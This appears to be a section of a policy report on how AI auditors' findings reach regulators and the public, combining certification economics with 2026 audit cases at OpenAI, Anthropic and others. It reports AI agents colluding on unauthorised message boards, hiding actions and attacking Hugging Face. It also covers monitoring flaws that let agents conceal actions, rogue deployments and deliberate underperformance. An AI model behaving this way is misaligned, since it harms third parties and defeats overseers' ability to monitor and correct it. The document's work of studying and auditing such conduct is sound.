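A minimum standard removes nearly 40% of the error, and nobody lies to the regulator with or without it. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a somewhat higher standard also helps when testing is costly. Fewer sellers take the test, which saves money, and the better information about those who do outweighs the loss.

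A monopoly certifier in their model charges more, tests fewer sellers and sets a higher pass mark than sellers would choose. This result differs from Lizzeri's because the two models differ in how often a seller has an innocent reason for silence. When tests can fail or cost some sellers too much, buyers do not assume that an uncertified product is the worst possible. When every test yields a result and costs nothing, as in Lizzeri's case, the minimum principle lowers the pass mark to the bottom of the scale, so a pass means almost nothing.

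Sellers may also choose harder tests if they have another use for a product that fails. An AI developer may have one, because its own staff can still use a model that is blocked from release. A developer that needs revenue from the release quickly would more likely want a test it is sure to pass.

Much of this depends on the regulator not knowing which test a developer has taken. If the regulator could see that, even when the developer withheld the result, the developer would have no reason to prefer one test to another. It would also have no reason to pay for any test, as under the duty to disclose in the previous section. A public register of tests would therefore work better alongside a duty to test than on its own.

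### When coarse grades tell the public more

The case for exact scores depends on developers applying for them. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) studies a certifier whose only goal is to inform the public, and finds that even this certifier should withhold some detail. In the model, a firm knows its own quality, and applying takes a fixed amount of time and effort, c.

With exact grades and uniform quality, only firms above 2c apply, by the same arithmetic as before. With a pass/fail grade, a firm that barely passes shares the reputation of all the others that pass, so it has more reason to apply. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honours" scheme, in which firms between c and 2c receive a plain pass and firms above 2c receive an exact grade. Their formulas give the following shares and squared errors:

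| Grading | Application cost 0.2 | Application cost 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 60% apply, error 0.005 | 20% apply, error 0.043 |
| Pass/fail at 0.5 | 50% apply, error 0.021 | 50% apply, error 0.021 |
| Honours | 80% apply, error 0.001 | 60% apply, error 0.011 |

Exact grading beats pass/fail when the cost of applying is low, but does worse once that cost exceeds about 0.31. The honours scheme does best at both costs. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that for a broad class of distributions, some coarse scheme beats exact grading, and that for some of these distributions the best scheme is pass/fail.

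In some markets, certification is viable only if grades are coarse. Suppose most firms are good, with a quality of 0.8 twice as common as a quality of 0.4. An uncertified firm then already has a fairly good reputation, so no firm will pay more than 1/3 for an exact grade, but some will pay up to 2/3 for a pass. If most frontier models were safe, the hardest problem for an auditor that reported exact scores might be attracting any customers.

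Existing labels fit the theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found data on 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries, and only five of these used exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's energy use and expected running cost. But five mandatory labels is a small sample, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen acknowledge that governments may be more likely to require a label where quality is easy to measure. Ease of measurement would then explain why the labels are both mandatory and detailed.

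Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model fits AI safety imperfectly because it puts quality on a single scale. They exclude cases such as hazardous chemicals, where failing on one attribute is enough to fail overall. An AI system that refuses every hacking request but helps someone make a pathogen is such a case, and averaging its two scores would hide the danger.

The model also sets the same cost for a firm whatever the certifier reports. A full audit report reveals more to an AI developer's competitors than a pass does, which strengthens the argument for coarse public certificates. This argument is much weaker for reports to a regulator that can keep a secret. At the confidential cost of 0.02 used earlier, 96% of developers would apply if the auditor reported exact scores, leaving almost no error, while a pass/fail report would leave an error of 0.021 however low the cost of applying.

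### Hiding failed applications

Certifiers also decide whether to reveal that a product failed. Scientific journals, rating agencies and organic food certifiers usually keep failures private. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Fear of Rejection?*, explain this as a service to sellers, who want to try for a demanding certificate without the stigma of a rejection.

A simplified version of their model has a strict certifier, which passes only the best products, and a lenient one, which passes anything fit to sell. Among products fit to sell, 30% are worth 1 and 70% are worth 0.4, and sellers do not know which kind they have. A seller whose product fails the strict test can then apply to the lenient certifier, but the delay costs the seller 10% of its payoff. Certification is free, and buyers pay what they think the product is worth.

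If all sellers go straight to the lenient certifier, each receives the average value, 0.58. A seller that secretly tries the strict certifier first has a 30% chance of receiving 1 and otherwise gets 0.9 × 0.58, averaging about 0.67. Every seller will therefore try the strict certifier first. Buyers then infer that the strict certifier has rejected any seller with a lenient certificate, and they pay only 0.4. The sellers' average payoff falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.55, which is below the original 0.58. No seller can avoid this by going straight to the lenient certifier, because buyers would assume the strict one had rejected it.

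If the strict certifier published its rejections, a first attempt there would bring sellers 0.55 on average, so they would go to the lenient certifier, which would bring them 0.58. All the sellers would be better off, but the strict certifier would have no customers, whereas it could charge up to about 0.085 per application if it kept rejections secret. Farhi and colleagues find that strict certifiers hide rejections whether or not they compete with one another. They also conclude that strict certifiers would not agree among themselves to publish, since doing so would either change nothing or lose them their business. A voluntary pledge by AI auditors to announce every failed assessment would face the same difficulty.

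Publishing rejections can also leave buyers knowing less. While rejections stay secret, the best products have strict certificates and the others have lenient ones, so an informed buyer can tell them apart. Once rejections are published, every product has a lenient certificate. Farhi and colleagues find that transparency never hurts sellers, that buyers may gain or lose, and that the case for transparency is stronger if buyers are naive. In the example, a buyer who did not realise that a lenient certificate implied a rejection would pay 0.58 for a product worth 0.4.

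Credit rating agencies can conceal ratings deliberately. According to Farhi and colleagues, the US Securities and Exchange Commission noted in 2008 that an agency might leave a rating unpublished if the firm disliked it, even after rejecting the firm's appeal. The firm would pay a "break-up fee" instead.

Some proposals for AI address the same problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, asks evaluators whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and what limits they faced on publication. The template helps only if evaluators are free to answer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a contract under which the developer can block publication of the findings but must still disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. A regulator would then at least know that an unpublished assessment existed. The regulator would also have to require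 the strict test to avoid driving developers towards lenient auditors.

### A truthful test that doubles approvals

The choices so far concern what happens to a test's results, but the test's design can also influence a decision, even when everyone sees every result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Before any investigation, both put the chance of guilt at 30%.

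In the AI version, 30 of every 100 models are safe, nobody knows which, and the regulator approves any model that it considers at least 50% likely to be safe. It approves no models without a test and the 30 safe ones with a perfect test.

An auditor that wanted as many approvals as possible would design a test that passes all 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones (3/7). A model that passes is then exactly 50% likely to be safe, which is just enough for approval, and a model that fails is certainly unsafe. The regulator approves 60 models, half of them unsafe, even though it knows how the test works, reasons correctly, and receives only true reports. With a perfect test, it would approve only the 30 safe models.

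The regulator gains nothing from this test. It would have made the right decision in 70 cases out of 100 if it had rejected every model. With the test, it is still right in 70 cases, correctly approving 30 safe models and correctly rejecting 40 unsafe ones. A perfect test would have let it decide all 100 cases correctly.

Such a test need not look suspicious. An overly short search for dangerous skills would work the same way, since it would miss those skills in some dangerous models but never find them in a harmless one. If it missed them in three out of seven dangerous models, the regulator would be in exactly this position.

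A regulator can force the auditor to design a better test by demanding more confidence. The share of models that the most favourable test can get approved is the share of safe models divided by the required confidence:

| Required confidence | Approved, per 100 models | Unsafe among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |

The regulator has to announce its demand before the auditor designs the test. If it asked for 75% confidence after the auditor had built the original test, it would reject all 60 models that passed, including the 30 safe ones.

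This example assumes that the auditor and the regulator start with the same information, as Kamenica and Gentzkow do, and that the auditor commits to its design. Voluntary disclosure of results does not remove the problem. Kamenica's (2019) review notes that the outcome is the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to learn and then decides which verifiable results to show. An enclave would issue genuine attestations for all 60 passes. Whoever controls the test and the pass mark therefore controls much of the decision.

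### Formal models written for AI

Economists developed these theories for securities, eco-labels, journals and courtrooms. Few formal models of AI certification have been published since 2025, and most concern other decisions, such as what a regulator should require, what a company will declare or how hard an auditor should inspect. No published model appears to let an AI auditor choose how much of its findings to reveal, so applying Lizzeri's result to AI relies on analogy.

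The closest work is *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026). In its model, a company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. The regulator wants companies that break the rule to expect a loss and companies that follow it to expect a profit. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues prove that the regulator can achieve this only if the set of failing results is closed and any random mixture of failing results also counts as a failure.

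A rule with several requirements can easily violate that condition. Suppose a model must score above 60% on two safety tests. One model scores 90% and 40%, and another scores 40% and 90%, so both fail. A company that sends each request to one of the two models at random, with equal probability, will score 65% on both tests and pass, although it has improved neither model. A user who wants dangerous help could keep asking until a request reached the weaker model for that task. The regulator can prevent this by treating all such mixtures as failures, but it will then reject some companies that comply.

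*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) studies companies that describe their planned uses of a model in whatever way makes it easiest to certify. It simulates 500 cases with eight types of use, each with a failure rate between 1% and 12%. Without a penalty, truthful declaration was the company's best choice in only 2.4% of cases, and the rate of certificates that the real uses did not support was 45.7%. At a penalty weight of 10, that rate fell to 0.21%, almost the same as with truthful declarations. Some companies would still have misreported their uses, since full honesty required a penalty weight of 939 in the most extreme case, but they could hide very little by doing so. The calculation assumes that the regulator can later observe how the company really uses the model.

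Other papers model how strict a standard should be. In *Delegation Rights* (2026), on AI agents acting for users, certification beats two simpler arrangements only when the permitted risk is between 0.022 and 0.047, about 17% of the range tried. A looser standard does little to reduce risk, and a tighter one costs too much to meet. These figures come from one set of chosen parameter values. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) shows that a weak standard can make products less safe if it applies only to firms that adapt a general model for a particular field, not to the model's developer.

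In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), an auditor checks whether a company has really removed someone's data from a model. The auditor chooses how intensively to inspect and whether to announce this in advance, but not what to tell others about the results. Dave and colleagues come closer to the question by treating what an evaluator publishes as a design problem of the kind that Kamenica and Gentzkow studied. But they simulate a market and do not solve for the evaluator's best rule, and they only sketch how their simulation could handle transparency laws. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), which proposes supervised exams for AI models, calls for more game theory on how companies would respond to them.

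### Choosing a format when audits are compulsory

A pass/fail finding suits a regulator that has only one decision to make, if the regulator chooses the pass mark. The regulator should also ask how often the test misses a dangerous model. The auditor can estimate this by running the test on models already known to have the dangerous skill. A test that misses three in seven such models would wrongly pass about eight or nine out of 20.

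Score bands suit rules that add safeguards in steps. DeMarzo and colleagues find that raising the lowest boundary makes such grades more informative, while the best place for the higher boundaries depends on the details. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper introducing MLCommons' safety benchmark, notes the risk that its own grades may not reflect uncertainty in the underlying scores. For example, with 400 tasks and bands five points wide, a model that solves 45% of such tasks in the long run is about equally likely to land in the band below 45% or the band above it. Auditors should therefore report the score's margin of error with each band.

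Full reports give a regulator the most information, and confidentiality makes them acceptable to developers, but they cannot make up for a weak test. Although a 200-page report on a search that was too short has more detail than a one-word pass, it is no better evidence of danger unless it also states how long the auditor searched and with what tools.

Compulsory audits remove the main argument for coarse reports, because the auditor no longer has to attract volunteers. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, if every firm received an exact grade, the public would make no error in estimating quality. The regulator can ask for the exact score, its margin of error and the method, while allowing the auditor to publish only a band.

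A legal duty that specifies the test also prevents a developer that fails from quietly moving to a lenient auditor. The law must cover tests that produce no result, since a developer could otherwise present a failure as an unfinished audit. The simplest rule is to withhold approval until the auditor completes the test.

Making audits and disclosure mandatory leaves open who writes the test, and makes that question more important. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses a small formal model to show that the more depends on a benchmark score, the more firms gain from steering the benchmark towards their own strengths. A regulator that lacks specialists may have to adopt a test written by an auditor or by the industry. If it adopts the test that misses three dangerous models in seven, it will approve 30 unsafe models out of 100, even if every developer is audited and every report is published in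 full.

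## What auditors report to regulators and the public in practice

In the best-documented AI audits of 2026, only the developer read the auditor's full findings. The auditor wrote a private report, the developer removed what it considered confidential, and regulators and the public read the same redacted version.

METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under a nondisclosure agreement, so it had no right to tell anyone outside OpenAI and Anthropic what it found. It has asked people not to say that it audited those models.

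### How a finding should travel

Brundage and colleagues describe what should happen to a finding, such as the 180 tasks solved out of 400, between the contract and the public summary:

1. The contract sets the scope. The auditor writes down its questions, measures and criteria for success before it sees any results.
2. The developer reads a draft. It can correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and reply to the preliminary conclusions. The auditor keeps a record of the replies and, where appropriate, includes them in the final audit record.
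3. The full report goes to the developer's board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, a regulator. It covers the scope and any exclusions, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommended repairs.
4. Other employees and government bodies may get a lightly redacted version.
5. The developer publishes a summary, and the auditor states whether the summary is fair. An arbitrator or a standard-setting body settles disputes about redactions.

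Under this design, the developer can narrow the scope at the start, dispute the draft and ask for redactions at the end, but it can't veto the conclusion. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. In the disclosure models, the regulator draws the same kind of inference from a developer's silence.

The words "in some cases" matter because in other cases a regulator would learn that the model was below the threshold, but perhaps not that it had solved 45% of the tasks.

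### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level measures the auditor's confidence in its conclusion, not the developer's safety, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What it may still miss |
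|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface; some internal documents | Skills that are hard to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the model's internals; samples of training logs; decision records; staff across several teams | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
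| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and safety decisions; records of computer use | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of hardware and training; unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though these estimates are very uncertain.

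In the running example, an AAL-1 auditor could report that three weeks of testing had put the model at 45%. The auditor would mostly have to take the developer's word that there was no stronger model in-house. An AAL-2 auditor would also check that customers were using the tested model, repeat some of the developer's own tests and investigate whether the model had underperformed on purpose. At AAL-3, the auditor would compare the developer's training runs with its records of computer use, which should expose any large undeclared run.

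Testing before a release often falls short of even AAL-1, the lowest level. OpenAI says it gives outside testers early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards, which is roughly the access AAL-1 requires. But Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

The levels also affect who sees the report. At AAL-3, an outside oversight body receives the unredacted version and can inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which would not guarantee that anyone outside the company reads the full report.

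### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was an early test of company-wide reporting. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security measures.

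Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Because the exercise covered a period rather than a product release, it could include models that no customer had used.

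In some earlier evaluations, companies could review and approve METR's reports before publication, but they had no right to approve the industry-wide report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR left out several supporting details without marking where.

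A company could also leave the pilot at any time before approving its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. Suppose ten developers join an assessment on these terms and three exceed a danger threshold. If two of those three leave, the public report will cover eight developers, one of them over the threshold. The apparent rate will be 12.5% instead of 30%, although every published statement is true. Nothing suggests that a fifth company left METR's pilot, but readers would not have known if one had.

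METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit option and its decisions about which redactions to contest. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, which makes the report less useful to a regulator, who has to make decisions about one company at a time. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what future assessments must disclose.

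### Six days at OpenAI

METR's next major report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concerned a single company, OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company invited outside researchers to examine how the agents had behaved. The report describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

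On 29 July, the parties agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions METR had proposed a day earlier in a post about how to investigate such incidents.

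The same post also raised questions that the agreement left out, including whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wanted investigators to judge whether the developer's planned repairs would address the causes. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

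The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's public presentation said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and kept compromising its systems after 13 July, but both matters were out of scope. METR could therefore establish that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack, but not whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions or fixed the problem. A regulator would need answers to both questions to decide whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests.

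OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out in a private draft that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI responded by supplying 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check the larger set, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

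The investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had far more text than three people could read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that Sol deliberately misled them.

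OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could publish the broad scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and METR marked the gap in the text. METR states that, beyond the gaps it marked, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This statement is useful because METR saw both versions, but readers have to trust its judgement of what is important.

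OpenAI influenced the report through its comments on the draft as well as through redaction. In response to the comments, METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. METR knew that a report could discourage other developers from inviting investigators after an incident, and it says this affected some of its decisions. It maintains that its substantive claims are sound.

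### A 61-page report with a short public summary

The disclosure terms were less open in another OpenAI project that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got only a broad summary.

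OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The summary appeared on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work ended, whereas the Hugging Face report had appeared ten days after the last visit. Delay can be reasonable when a report describes a security flaw, since early publication might help an attacker, but there seems to be less reason to stop evaluators from saying that something is missing. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

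METR also reviews reports that developers write about themselves. It published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one on 20 October and the other on 5 November. Readers can compare the developer's argument with an outsider's criticism of it. But the developer has chosen which risks to discuss and how to frame them, so this format is better for finding weak arguments than for finding omissions.

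### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors get much of their information from a developer's staff. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on that investigation, and the two sides gave different reasons.

Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

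Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

The third employee, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

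OpenAI said the three employees it dismissed had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But it told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the mishandling of information went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests this work was part of the complaint. The Wall Street Journal's first report, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also cited people who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. METR declined to comment.

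The public record does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said which information the employees mishandled, and the employees cannot prove what the company told them in conversation. If OpenAI is right, its rules did not prevent improper disclosures during sensitive work. If the employees are right, a person can lose a job for helping an auditor the company invited. In either case, other employees may talk less freely to auditors, who may never learn what they left out.

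The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, and urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators. A month earlier, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had asked OpenAI in a letter what role that committee played in the company's work with independent auditors. The employees feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI did not do this in the following weeks, and it said that it agreed with their recommendations.

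### From pledges to signed contracts

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. At the end of the month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR reports that they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary and created no new regulation.

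Anthropic followed its pledge with its agreements with Accenture and METR. OpenAI signed contracts in November with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents as pilots:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this.
- METR will run two assessments, covering alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward).
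- Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will monitor and help debug training runs.

OpenAI uses the word "assessment" broadly enough to include Goodfire's work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. The other three projects are closer to audits.

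Apollo's contract has the clearest published rules on disclosure. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it could not assess. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, so a reader might learn that a conclusion rests on evidence only Apollo and OpenAI have seen. Readers of the summary of the monitoring tests could not learn this.

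The contract is stricter about what employees say. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. (The contract calls this confirmation an attestation, which is unrelated to hardware attestation.) If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a mistaken remark as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate and damaging remark out of the report if no document supports it.

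OpenAI's protocols also cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, such a period gives a company time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the conditions its staff will work under, so readers can know them before seeing the results.

The contracts give assessors less than Altman promised. Their access depends on what each evaluation needs, while an employee on a safety team can follow a problem wherever it leads. OpenAI says the pilots support its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi notes that the company did not mention Altman's earlier pledge and argues that it appears to be retreating from that pledge. That is a fair reading of the terms, though OpenAI calls these contracts a first phase and plans more.

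Developers have reason to limit access to protect proprietary information as well as to avoid embarrassment. Reuters reported in October that they worry about evaluators taking this information to rivals, and METR already works with several developers. During the tests of OpenAI's monitoring, staff accompanied the evaluators, and the computers the evaluators used stayed in the building. Such precautions protect the developer's secrets without limiting what the auditor may conclude.

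### Who counts as independent

The accord asks for an "independent" auditor, a word people in the field use in different ways. Brundage and colleagues require that payment not depend on the result and that the lead auditor own no shares in the company. Other team members would have to disclose any shares they hold. People who recently worked for the developer could help with a narrow technical task but should not lead the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

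Brundage and colleagues would limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. In other industries, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of annual fees, but they suggest that AI may need a higher limit because there are few frontier developers. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord, each paying the same amount, would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is above both levels.

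METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it meets the most obvious test of independence. It does accept free access to models and the computing time to run them, and used about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some of the people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees.

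Unlike the first announcements from Anthropic and Accenture, these disclosures let readers judge the conflict of interest. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, and according to NPR neither company's press release addressed this. Some ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise to do the work will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

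The voluntary standard AEF-1 calls for evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. In an open letter described by Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 researchers and evaluators went further, urging companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. METR did not have full editorial control in any of its three 2026 projects at OpenAI and other companies, because the developers could redact evidence from all three.

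### What the law requires

Legislators began to write rules for auditors in 2026, but the rules deal more with who may audit than with who must see the results. California governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators.

The two laws left major questions open. Newsom also appointed a group of experts to recommend in November whether California should require developers to host embedded evaluators, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. A regulator can use a registry to look up who performed an audit, but not to determine whether four days of testing were enough or whether a developer may remove findings it dislikes.

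The European Union has more detailed rules on reporting. NPR says the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. Developers that sign it promise to have qualified, independent outsiders test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

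Under the Code, the developer writes a report on each such model and sends it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. It also passes on outside evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality agreements allow, so the AI Office might not see an evaluator's own findings. In that case, the AI Office can use its powers under the Act to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The public gets only a summary, if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

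There are good arguments for and against making audits compulsory. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may otherwise test models to reassure the public rather than to find problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power, and that only a legal mandate covering the extent of the evaluations would change this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they run assessments only to satisfy the law. Doing the minimum would also make it harder for auditors to win support inside a company for deeper changes.

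O'Shaughnessy's warning applies most strongly to a law that only asks for "an audit", because even an empty certificate can be very valuable to a developer. A law that specified the auditors' time and access, and who receives their findings, would make it harder for developers to do the minimum. In Congress, the Frontier Act would write testing requirements into federal law, and Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote on it in the autumn of 2026. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, but the statement does not oblige any developer to give evaluators access.

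### Direct results and developers' summaries

The arrangements described so far differ most in what reaches a regulator:

| Arrangement | Who reads the full findings | What the developer can remove | What a regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR; each company for its own part | Any non-public information about itself | The public report |
| Hugging Face investigation | METR, Redwood and OpenAI | Any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | The public report |
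| Tests of OpenAI's monitoring | METR, Redwood and OpenAI | Sensitive information, and the evaluators cannot disclose its removal | The public summary |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Apollo and OpenAI | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Two public reports |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer and its evaluators | Sensitive commercial information, from the public summary | The developer's report, plus outside reports where contracts allow |
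| A government institute's own test | The institute | Nothing from the institute's own copy | The result itself |

Only the last arrangement reliably gives officials a result that the developer has not filtered. The double-blind pilot on Gemini did not change this, because the evaluator sent its confidential report to Google. In all the voluntary arrangements, officials who want more than the public version have to ask the developer.

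After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress sought information from OpenAI. Representative Greg Casar wrote in August to ask for the logs of the incidents, and Senator Blumenthal sent questions in September. In a second letter, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient. The company had not released the logs and had instead referred him to its own publications and to the assessment by METR and Redwood. OpenAI had agreed on the scope of that assessment and could redact its text.

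A state can also sue, which may allow it to compel a company to produce documents. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that, according to the state's attorney general, showed a "loss of control". But lawsuits are slow and come after the harm. A regulator that wants to act before a release could require the auditor to send it the full report on the day the developer receives it, and to notify it of any audit that a company has abandoned. The developer could still correct errors and protect its secrets in the public version, but it could no longer decide whether the regulator learns that the model solved 180 tasks.

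## How payment by the audited firm affects auditors' reports

Sending the auditor's full report to the regulator does little good if the auditor has already softened it. One reason to soften a report is money. In accounting and credit rating, the audited firm pays the auditor and usually also chooses it, and AI developers that hire commercial evaluators do the same. Payment can affect a report in four ways:

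- The auditor fears that a harsh report will cost it the client.
- The firm obtains several assessments, or sounds out several auditors, and uses the most favourable. This is auditor shopping.
- The auditor also sells the firm consulting or other services, and could lose that income too.
- The auditor comes to see things the client's way without noticing.

Economists say a firm has captured its auditor when the auditor biases reports in the firm's favor in return for money or future business. Fines for dishonesty can deter capture, but they don't deter firms from shopping for a favorable report, which works even if every auditor is honest.

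### What a client is worth

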